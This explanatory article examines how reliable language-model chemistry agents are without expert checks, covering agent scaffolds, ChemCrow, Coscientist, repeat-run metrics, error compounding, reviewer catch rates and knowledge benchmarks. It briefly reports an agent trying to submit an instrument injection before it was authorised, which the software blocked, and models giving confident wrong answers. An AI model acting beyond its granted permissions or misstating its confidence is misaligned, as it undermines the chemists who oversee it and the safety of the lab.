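# How reliable language-model agents are on laboratory chemistry tasks when no expert checks them

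## What a chemistry agent does and where a chemist would normally check it

A chemistry agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with chemical tools. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it submits an answer. An action can be a literature search, a call to a program that predicts reaction products, a request for a spectrum or a command to a laboratory robot. Since 2023 chemists have built these agents to plan syntheses, identify unknown compounds and decide which experiment an instrument should run next. A trained chemist normally does this work or checks it. How far anyone can use an agent's unchecked results depends on what the agent does at each stage and which checks are missing.

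### One run, from request to structure

Structure elucidation, which means working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, is a simple example of the loop. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MolQuest*, built a simulated laboratory for this task using real spectra from recent journal articles. The agent starts with a sample number and a list of 14 simulated instruments, and every call has a simulated cost. A run on one compound in the collection, which has ten carbon atoms, could go as follows.

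The user asks the agent to identify the sample, and the model calls tools for the molecular weight and formula. These tools stand in for mass spectrometry, which turns molecules into ions and measures their mass-to-charge ratio. They return a weight of 222.35 and the formula C₁₀H₂₂O₃S, which has too many hydrogen atoms for the molecule to contain a ring or a carbon–carbon double bond.

The model then requests NMR spectra. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies at which its atomic nuclei absorb energy. Those frequencies depend on each nucleus's surroundings, so they indicate which groups of atoms the molecule contains. The molecule's 22 hydrogen atoms give only three signals, one from 18 hydrogens in methyl groups and two from hydrogens on carbons next to oxygen. Its ten carbons also give only three signals,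 so the molecule must have two identical halves. The model submits dineopentyl sulfite, in which a bridge of sulfur and oxygen joins two branched carbon chains. Its answer includes a line of text that encodes the structure, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason of one to three sentences.

A chemist reviewing this answer would ask what other structures fit. Moving one of the chains from oxygen to sulfur gives a sulfonate ester, which has the same atoms and therefore the same mass. Its two chains would give separate NMR signals, so the NMR data rule it out. If the agent had checked only the mass and guessed the sulfonate ester, it would have submitted a valid structure with the right formula and a stated confidence. That would be a silent error, a mistake that leaves a complete and plausible but wrong result. A loud error is visible, for example because it stops the work or a tool returns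 an error message.

Real runs are often longer. *Crucible* (2026), a test in which agents use working chemical software, includes part of a trace (the full record of a run's text, tool calls and results) in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 18 tool calls to identify one compound. The model had a formula and a mass spectrum with ten peaks, but no database to search. It found that the formula differed by C₂H₄ from that of dabigatran etexilate, an anticoagulant, and built a candidate from the drug's structure. A program that scores candidates against the spectrum rated an isomer (a molecule with the same atoms connected differently) slightly higher. The model still ranked its own candidate first because one peak matched the loss of a side chain that this candidate has, and that candidate was correct. A reviewer who saw only the final answer could not have known that the model went against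 the software's score because of one peak.

### The model and the software around it

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the base model, which is the language model itself, and the scaffold, which is the software around it. The scaffold writes the prompts, passes on the tool calls, adds each result to the history and repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met.

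The base model only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, runs the tools. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in the agent ChemCrow. The model writes a "Thought" about the state of the task, then an "Action" that names a tool, then the input for that tool. Text generation pauses while the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the model under the heading "Observation". The model's next thought can then take that result into account.

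The scaffold therefore determines what an agent can do. The agent in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) has curated tools and general notes on reading spectra, but it cannot write code or browse the web. It sorts a rough list of peaks into likely fragments and assembles the fragments into candidate structures. Other scaffolds give the model a search engine, a Python interpreter and a robot. In their critical review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) add to the description the environment on which the tools act and the person or institution that delegated the work. They attribute a result to the whole configuration, because changing the available commands can alter the outcome even when the model stays the same.

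### The cycle of chemical work

Identifying a compound is one task in what chemists call the design-make-test-analyse cycle. They choose a molecule or a set of reaction conditions, run the reaction, measure the product, interpret the data and start again. An agent can contribute at any stage, and its output depends on the stage.

| Stage | What the agent produces | What a chemist would look for |
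|---|---|---|
| Design | A molecule and a route to it | Steps that would fail on this molecule; starting materials that nobody sells |
| Make | A protocol, in words or as robot code | Wrong quantities, a wrong order of addition, hazards |
| Test | A choice of measurement, and the data from it | Empty injections, contamination, a poorly chosen method |
| Analyse | An interpretation and the next hypothesis | Other structures or causes that fit the same data |

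Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, distinguish three design problems: predicting a compound's properties, generating a molecule with the desired properties, and predicting how to synthesise it. Route planning usually works by retrosynthesis, which means reasoning backwards from the target through simpler and simpler molecules to chemicals a laboratory can buy.

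After the reaction, the flask or well usually holds a mixture. Liquid chromatography pushes the dissolved mixture through a packed column that holds some components back longer than others, so they come out separately. Many laboratories connect the column to a mass spectrometer (LC-MS), which gives a mass for each component. The usual measure of success is the yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

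Yield is easy to confuse with conversion, the share of the starting material that has reacted. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, from a search for the best oxidant for making an azo dye. Two hypochlorite-based oxidant systems used up nearly all the starting material but gave far less dye than potassium permanganate. An agent that ranked the conditions by conversion would have recommended poor ones without any step in the run failing.

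Mistakes also carry over from one step of the cycle to the next. An agent that misinterprets a result bases its next design on that error, then turns the flawed design into commands. Wrong commands are more serious in a self-driving laboratory, where algorithms select the experiments and automated equipment carries them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false sentence, which is merely undesirable, with an incorrect command, which can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

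### Three points of review

Chemists normally check the work at three points. Before a run, they read the plan and assess whether the route is plausible, the quantities are right, and the mixture could overheat or give off something toxic. During the run, they watch the reaction and the instrument and can stop or change the procedure. Before anyone uses the result, they look at the raw data, consider other explanations and, when much depends on the answer, compare the product with an authentic sample.

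Expert review is a check by a qualified chemist at any of these points. An agent works without expert oversight when at least one of these checks is missing. This definition is deliberately broad because a check at one point may not catch problems at another. If nobody reads the spectra, the agent can report a compound it never made, even if a chemist approved the plan. If nobody reads the protocol, the procedure can be physically dangerous to run, and a chemist who reads the spectra afterward is too late to prevent harm.

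The dye experiment by Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto had all three. Their agent chose and interpreted LC-MS measurements on a real instrument. It also proposed the set of reactions, but experimental chemists reviewed that design and people prepared the 28-well plate. The agent then drafted limits for the campaign, covering the objective, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. A researcher approved the limits and separately switched on the agent's ability to act. The software blocked an injection that the agent tried to submit before it was switched on.

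The researcher could stop the agent at any moment during the campaign but never did. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, however, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no procedure for amending approved limits, so the change went into the campaign record without formal approval. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The researcher could have supervised the agent throughout that stretch, but it is doubtful how much they did.

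After the measurements, three organic chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the product. The team also synthesised an authentic sample of the dye, which matched the product in chromatography and mass spectrometry.

Software also checked the agent's requests. In the main record of the campaign, it refused or deferred 12 requests, out of 465 tool calls of all kinds, for reasons such as a full queue or an instrument already in use. Liu and colleagues call these checks operational rather than chemical. The checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. It was the chemists' job to catch any misread spectrum, because the software could not.

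The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these arrangements without distinguishing between them. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong number in a later command, while a person who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. They add that if the agent does something irreversible before asking, the person has only been notified and has no control.

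### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Programs that interpret chemical data are much older than language models. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965, inferred structures from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not fit. It followed explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect each step. In 2023 two groups independently connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to chemical tools and laboratory hardware.

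The central model of Coscientist, an agent from Carnegie Mellon University, could issue commands to search the web, run Python code, look up equipment documentation and carry out an experiment. In its best-known demonstration, Coscientist planned two standard reactions for joining carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It looked up conditions, picked the right reactants from the available chemicals, calculated volumes and wrote the program for a liquid-handling robot. The first version of the program used the wrong name for a heating-module function. This error was easy to detect, and the agent corrected it after consulting the documentation. Later analysis of the mixtures found both expected products.

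The developers reported that no human decision-making went into this experiment, although people moved the plates by hand. People had also chosen the two reactions and stocked the plate with a short list of suitable reagents, which ruled out many mistakes before the agent began. Coscientist had more direct help in a task that involved identifying coloured solutions from their absorption of light, where it needed a prompt telling it to think about how different colours absorb. In a remote commercial laboratory, its code for a chromatography run executed successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample and was visible in the data. When the agent tried to optimise a reaction, it picked conditions from published datasets and received the recorded yields, so nobody ran a new reaction.

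ChemCrow, from a team at EPFL, the University of Rochester and IBM Research, gave a language model 18 expert-designed tools, including a literature search, a reaction predictor, a retrosynthesis planner and checks for explosives and chemical weapons. Given requests as short as "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent", it arranged syntheses of the repellent DEET and three known catalysts on RoboRXN, IBM's robotic platform. When the platform rejected a procedure, for instance because it specified too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until the platform accepted it.

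Bran and colleagues describe these four syntheses as autonomous, but the tool that launches them requires the user's permission first. They note that automated platforms in general operate under "a heavy level of review and control by human operators", and they concede that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result. The syntheses are therefore mainly evidence that the model could call existing tools in a sensible order.

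The check on the products was fairly light. According to the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the evidence for each of the four products was the mass of its ionised molecule. For DEET, the measured mass was 192.14 and the calculated mass was 192. The known starting materials make the identifications credible, but mass cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, and that difference matters for two of the catalysts.

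People did more of the work in a separate project. A user directed ChemCrow, step by step, to train a statistical model on measured light absorption and to choose a new coloured compound from 35 candidates. The compound was made in round-bottom flasks rather than the robot's steel reactors, and both NMR and mass spectrometry confirmed its structure. It absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, compared with a target of 369, and the statistical model's typical error was 37 nanometres. Four chemists and a second language model graded ChemCrow's written answers to a set of chemical tasks and disagreed about the quality of the answers.

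Zhu and Cai conclude that the two systems closed parts of the design-make-test-analyse cycle in a bounded setting, but that there were too few demonstrations to show how often a rare hazard would occur. They also object to rating such systems by a single level of autonomy, because one system may plan novel experiments but need a person to carry every plate, while another may run an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol. They want each report to state separately who chose the goal, who turned it into actions, which limits held whatever the model did, and how success was measured. Later projects that report near-autonomous discovery should answer the same questions.

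## What an average accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy score is the share of test tasks that an agent gets right. A laboratory that wants to use an agent's results unchecked also needs to know whether the agent will fail the same task again, how errors build up over a long job, how much damage they do and whether anyone would notice them. Two agents with the same score can differ in all of these.

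### Repeated runs

An erratic agent and a predictable one can both score 80% on a set of unknown compounds. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of identifying any given compound each time it tries. The predictable agent always identifies the same 80% of the compounds and never identifies the other 20%.

Two measures distinguish the erratic agent from the predictable one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. The erratic agent fails all five attempts with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so its pass@5 is 99.97%. It succeeds on all five with probability 0.8⁵, so its pass^5 is only 33%. The predictable agent scores 80% on both measures because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task.

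In practice testers estimate these probabilities from repeated runs. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents that introduced pass^k, gives the formulas. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes and only one contains two failures. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 62% and that of pass@2 is 98%.

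*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's ability and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Many papers give neither and report only first-attempt success, often from a single run. Pass@k is a fair measure when there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as comparison with an authentic sample. Without such a check, a chemist who gets five different structures from an agent does not know which one to use.

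Real agents fall between the two extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by nine points in first-attempt success (66.5% to 57.4%), but by 30 points in pass^20, the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts (47.5% to 17.6%). An agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 3,500, so Opus 5 is much closer to the predictable agent. Chemistry agents have done worse on this measure. Ríos-García and colleagues found that pass^k fell below 5% within four to six attempts on structure elucidation and inorganic ion identification.

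The predictable agent is easier to supervise if a chemist can find out which tasks it fails. For example, if it always fails on compounds with several stereocentres, the chemist can check those and leave the rest. The erratic agent's errors could be anywhere, so the chemist has to check everything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The erratic agent gets 0.36 and the predictable agent gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

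An agent's stated confidence could also help a chemist decide which results to check, but only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The erratic agent could report 80% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but this would not help the chemist choose. Rabanser and colleagues use "discrimination" to mean how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Across 15 models, they found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent releases, while discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a test of general assistance.

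### Majority votes and systematic errors

Repeating a run and taking the most common answer helps the erratic agent, because at least three of its five attempts are right 94% of the time. The predictable agent stays at 80% because its errors are systematic. It makes the same mistakes in every run, so the most common answer is still wrong.

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to write a script to simulate how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. In the basic configuration, 99 of 100 scripts failed, all because the agent chose an option that subtracted the drift of the selected atoms instead of the drift of the whole system. A vote among these scripts would almost always have picked a wrong one. Adding a second model that marked the relevant passages in the software manual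 raised the number of correct scripts to 66 in 100.

Voting, which means taking the most common answer from repeated attempts, can even make results worse. Suppose a model gives the right structure 30% of the time, one particular wrong structure 50% of the time and scattered answers otherwise. A vote over 64 attempts would be right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the problems in a hard science test.

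Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence when a model's errors coincide. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two sizes of one model family with reasoning mode on and off. The probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and voting helped about as much overall, relative to the room for improvement, but the remaining errors were more likely to look like a consensus.

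Using several different models is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. If five models each scored 80% and erred independently, all five would be wrong on 0.03% of tasks. If all five are instead wrong on 10% of tasks, no method of choosing among their answers can score above 90%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calls this limit a co-failure ceiling.

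### Long chains of steps

A synthesis campaign consists of many steps, and an error in one can spoil the rest. If each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. A 20-step chain succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves this formula for the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 14 steps with 95% reliability per step, and at 69 steps with 99%. A gain of four percentage points on a short test can therefore mean that an agent can complete a job about five times as long with the same chance of success.

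The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that their accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. None of these assumptions holds exactly. If the 5% error rate came entirely from runs in which the agent misread the request at the start and got every step wrong, the other 95% of runs would have no errors. If one mistake makes the next more likely, long runs can do worse than the formula predicts.

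There is some evidence that success falls faster on longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would succeed on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. However, the average success rate across ten models was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, and a constant error rate cannot explain that levelling off either.

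Sinha and colleagues tested one possible cause by asking models to keep a running total of numbers and inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on the next turn, and this affected larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect, so it is probably less of a problem for current agents than for the simpler models in that experiment.

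If a check after each step catches 80% of errors and the agent corrects every error caught, a 5% error rate per step falls to 1%, and the 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) model runs in which errors can persist. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Only about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps if recovery is impossible, compared with about 60% if a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

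To recover from an error, an agent must act on the evidence of it, so a warning in the record is not enough. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks, using the model Claude to label each run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. No human has checked the labels yet, and the sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

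Park and colleagues tested how much better software improved an agent's success on a five-stage simulation. The basic agent completed all five stages correctly in 29.7% of runs, equivalent to about 78% per stage. They then added a standard way to pass data between stages, records of earlier successful runs, and a committee of models that reviewed each stage. Success rose to 74.7%, or about 94% per stage. More reasoning raised it to 90%, or about 98% per stage. Small improvements at each stage therefore made a large difference to the whole run, though checking accounts for only part of the gain.

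### Silent errors and severity

The size of an error partly determines whether it is loud (visible) or silent (plausible but wrong), and a smaller error can be more dangerous because it is silent. Park and colleagues give the example of a simulation that should calculate the positions of atoms every 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). If an agent sets the interval to 1 femtosecond, the error is benign, because it wastes computing time but gives a valid result. At 10 femtoseconds the simulation crashes, which is a loud error. At 3 femtoseconds it finishes but gives wrong values that look reasonable, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

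Agents are more likely to notice an obvious error than a subtle one. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in tool results. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%.

An accuracy score also leaves out severity. Reporting a yield of 71% when the true figure is 74% counts as one error, and so does telling a robot to add water to a flask of sodium hydride, which releases hydrogen and enough heat to ignite it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses a standard measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. For an agent that makes several kinds of error, expected harm is the sum of each kind's probability times its average severity.

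The three agents below all score 80%, with 20 errors in 100 tasks. The costs are illustrative, in units of one repeated run.

| Agent | Loud errors (cost 1) | Silent errors (cost 10) | Hazardous instructions (cost 1,000) | Expected harm per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly loud | 18 | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| Mostly silent | 2 | 18 | 0 | 182 |
| One hazard | 2 | 17 | 1 | 1,172 |

The second agent does almost five times as much harm as the first, and the third about 31 times as much. A single instruction accounts for 85% of the third agent's total. Assigning different amounts of harm to each type of error would change these ratios, but the agents would stay in the same order as long as silent errors were rated more harmful than loud ones and hazards more harmful than either.

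Pan and colleagues describe a common pattern among agents in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the rare disaster. But their severity scale runs only from 0.25 to 1, so the worst violation counts only as much as four mild ones. That range is too narrow for a laboratory, where the result of an error can range from a wasted afternoon to a fire.

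### What gets past a reviewer

Review removes some errors, and the share that remains depends on three rates. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the share of wrong results that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of right results that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of approved results that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The numerator represents the wrong results that the reviewer approves, and the denominator represents all the results the reviewer approves. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 20% are wrong (e = 0.2), and the reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong results (d = 0.7) and 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05). Of the 200 wrong results, the reviewer rejects 140 and approves 60. Of the 800 right ones, the reviewer rejects 40 and approves 760. So 60 of the 820 approved results are wrong, or about 7%.

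A better agent or a better reviewer would reduce the share of approved results that are wrong. With the same reviewer, an agent that errs 5% of the time leaves 1.6% of approved results wrong. With the original agent, the reviewer would have to catch about 96% of errors to bring the share below 1%. False alarms barely affect the share, but they take up time, and users may stop trusting a reviewer who raises too many.

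The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but silent errors are harder to catch than loud ones. Suppose half of the errors are loud and half are silent, and a reviewer catches 91% of the loud ones and 59% of the silent ones, the rates Wang and colleagues cite for agents. The reviewer then catches 75% of all errors, but 82% of those missed are silent. Approved results therefore contain fewer errors than unreviewed ones, but the remaining errors are harder to find on average.

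A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together miss 9%, and about 2.4% of approved results would be wrong. If both miss the same errors, about 7% of approved results would still be wrong. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. Two copies of the same model reading the same spectrum are unlikely to meet that condition.

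### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they happen once in a thousand runs, and a short test will probably miss them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, which is about 3/n when p is small.

An agent that completes a hundred runs without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 3%, or about 30 failures in the next thousand runs. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The approximation is poor for very small numbers of runs, but the exact calculation shows that ChemCrow's four successful syntheses would leave open a failure rate as high as 53%, even if they were a random sample of possible requests. This supports Zhu and Cai's doubts about rare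 hazards.

The bound also depends on which tasks the testers ran and what share of the failures they could detect. If they notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they run one easy synthesis 300 times, they learn very little about other syntheses. The predictable agent could pass all 300 runs and still fail on a fifth of all compounds. Pan and colleagues add that evidence can become invalid when someone changes the model, a prompt or a tool.

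One recommendation is to concentrate tests on conditions that make failure more likely, such as ambiguous instructions, corrupted memory and faulty tools. This finds dangerous behaviour with fewer runs. However, the failure rate under such stress differs from the rate in ordinary use, so these tests are better for finding faults to fix than for estimating how often a laboratory would meet them.

### Scores that are too low

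A score can also understate an agent's ability. Many molecules have several workable synthetic routes, and a grader that accepts only the published one marks the others wrong. A grader that compares structures as text can likewise reject a correct answer, because one molecule can have several valid text encodings.

Faulty answer keys can affect a large part of a test. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because an earlier audit had found that they had wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. On the remaining tasks, all the agents were significantly more accurate, and their confidence generally matched their results better. The faulty keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by checking the final state of the records, so an agent can reach it by any valid path.

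Some failures come from the software around the model. In one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed the controlling agent in 26. In 25 of those 26, the software then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. Scores also usually count declining to answer as a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person, which in a laboratory is often better than giving a wrong answer.

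Graders sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. A score of 80% could come from an agent that is right 90% of the time, if the grader rejects one in nine of its correct answers, or from an agent that is right 75% of the time, if the grader accepts one in five of its wrong answers.

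## Written tests of chemical knowledge and laboratory safety

Written tests are the easiest way to measure what language models know about chemistry. Testers give a model a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers and count the correct replies. The model usually has no chemistry tools, so the scores mostly measure what an agent's base model knows rather than how the agent uses that knowledge.

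### Knowledge compared with chemists

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) presents ChemBench, a broad test with 2,788 questions on undergraduate and graduate chemistry. The team wrote or collected 1,039 questions by hand and generated the rest semi-automatically. At least two scientists besides the original author reviewed each question.

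For a human comparison, 19 volunteers answered questions from a subset of 236 on a purpose-built website. Of the 16 who described their experience, 13 were doctoral students with a master's degree, two were beyond a first postdoctoral post and one had a bachelor's degree. The volunteers could not skip questions. On some questions they could use aids such as web search and the drawing program ChemDraw, but they could not consult a language model or another person.

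The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist, and many other models beat the average chemist. These results mainly reflect the models' breadth of knowledge. A doctoral student in polymer chemistry has little reason to remember toxicology or chemical law, while a model can be trained on textbooks from every subfield. On questions from a German certification exam on restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists 3%. Partly correct answers counted as wrong, which may explain some of that gap, and few working chemists would try to answer such questions from memory.

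The models did badly on some tasks that chemists consider basic. o1-preview correctly predicted the number of signals in a compound's NMR spectrum 22% of the time. This task requires finding which atoms are equivalent by symmetry, and it is one of the first checks a chemist makes on a proposed structure. The comparison with people is a little unfair because the chemists saw a drawing of the molecule, while the models received only a line of text. The models also often did no better than chance at predicting which of two molecules medicinal chemists would prefer to pursue.

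Searching the literature did not fill the gaps in factual knowledge. Mirza and colleagues tested PaperQA2, an agent that searches scientific papers. They suggest that it fell short because the missing facts are in specialised databases, where the chemists had looked them up.

All these scores are for models from 2024, which their developers have since replaced several times. The models' weaknesses are more interesting than their ranking, because later tests examined whether newer models share them.

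### Reasoning about structures

A model can answer a question about a well-known molecule from memory. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this with ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions that a program generates from molecular structures. The questions use SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol.

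Models trained to reason before answering got 50% to 57% of the questions right at their highest settings, while models without that training got 3% to 7%. The scores varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Result for reasoning models |
|---|---|
| Predict a molecule's score from additive contributions of its parts | 95–100% |
| Find the structure of a small molecule (up to ten non-hydrogen atoms) from NMR data | 73–94% |
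| Count the carbon atoms | 74–92% |
| Write a systematic name for a drug-like molecule | 29–44% |
| Find the structure of a larger molecule from two-dimensional NMR data | 10 of 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The first task was mostly arithmetic, which may be why it was the easiest. The NMR results are impressive for models without tools, but the spectra were simulated and the models were given the correct molecular formula. Spectra of real samples can also contain signals from solvent and impurities.

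One experiment showed that some of the apparent understanding came from a shortcut. The same molecule can be written as many valid SMILES strings, and software usually picks a standard one. Runcie and colleagues marked two atoms in a molecule and asked for the number of bonds on the shortest path between them. At its highest setting, o3-mini got 89% right with standard strings, but its performance fell by about 40% when the team listed the atoms of the same molecules in a random order. In the standard strings, one marked atom always came first, so the model could often infer the distance from the position of the other. Naming molecules was about equally hard for o3-mini with either kind of string, so shortcuts do not explain every result.

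More recent models still have trouble with predictions of this sort. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (October 2026), Su, Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models are newer than any in ChemBench but at least one release behind the best models of that autumn. On two drug-discovery datasets, most of them did little better than chance at predicting whether a compound was active, although they were given its full structure.

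The models' estimates of reaction yield were off by 32 to 56 percentage points on average. Predicting the mean yield every time would have been off by 22. An agent might still use such estimates to rank conditions if its errors were all in the same direction, but they are too inaccurate to use as yields.

The team then hid each molecule's identity by giving the models a related molecule and describing the change that would turn it into the hidden one, such as a different functional group. The models could work out the hidden molecule's structure 86% to 100% of the time, so they had the information they needed. In another condition, the team also told the models the related molecule's known activity and labelled it as belonging to that related molecule.

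Claude Opus 4.8 then copied the neighbour's label every time on both activity tasks, so it was right 100% of the time when the two molecules behaved alike and 0% when they differed. Half the pairs matched, so its overall accuracy was 50%, the same as random guessing. When the team replaced the label with a false one, some models' predictions changed to match it.

Copying from a similar molecule can be reasonable, because similar molecules often behave alike and a chemist with no other information would also rely on the resemblance. But medicinal chemists modify molecules to change their properties, and a model whose predictions never reflect the modification is useless for predicting its effect.

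### Confidence and guessing

Mirza and colleagues asked several of the models in ChemBench to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For some models, the ratings had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 rated its confidence at 1 for the one question it got right and at an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. That is only seven questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings on hazard symbols were hardly more useful, averaging 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones. A chemist who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed many errors.

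Ordinary scoring encourages guessing. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests reward guessing in this way and so reinforce overconfidence during training. Their test penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. It covers general knowledge in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science rather than chemistry specifically, but it gives the best recent figures on whether leading models decline questions they cannot answer correctly.

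The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, calls its main measure of guessing the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' page on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In October 2026 the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

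These rates don't measure how often a model knows the answer, so they can mislead someone who wants to use its answers unchecked. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 gave the largest share of right answers and GPT-6.2 Astra the second largest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so some of the figures below were calculated from the published ones by subtraction. All of the figures are approximate.

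| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about 57%, five times Carbon's. But it has fewer questions that it can't answer correctly, so it gives wrong answers only about twice as often. Per 100 questions, Fable gives seven more wrong answers than Carbon and leaves 28 fewer without a full answer. Carbon is therefore the safer choice if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a missing one. In a laboratory that ratio could easily be higher, because someone may put a wrong answer straight into a protocol, whereas a missing one would send them to a reference book.

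### Laboratory hazards

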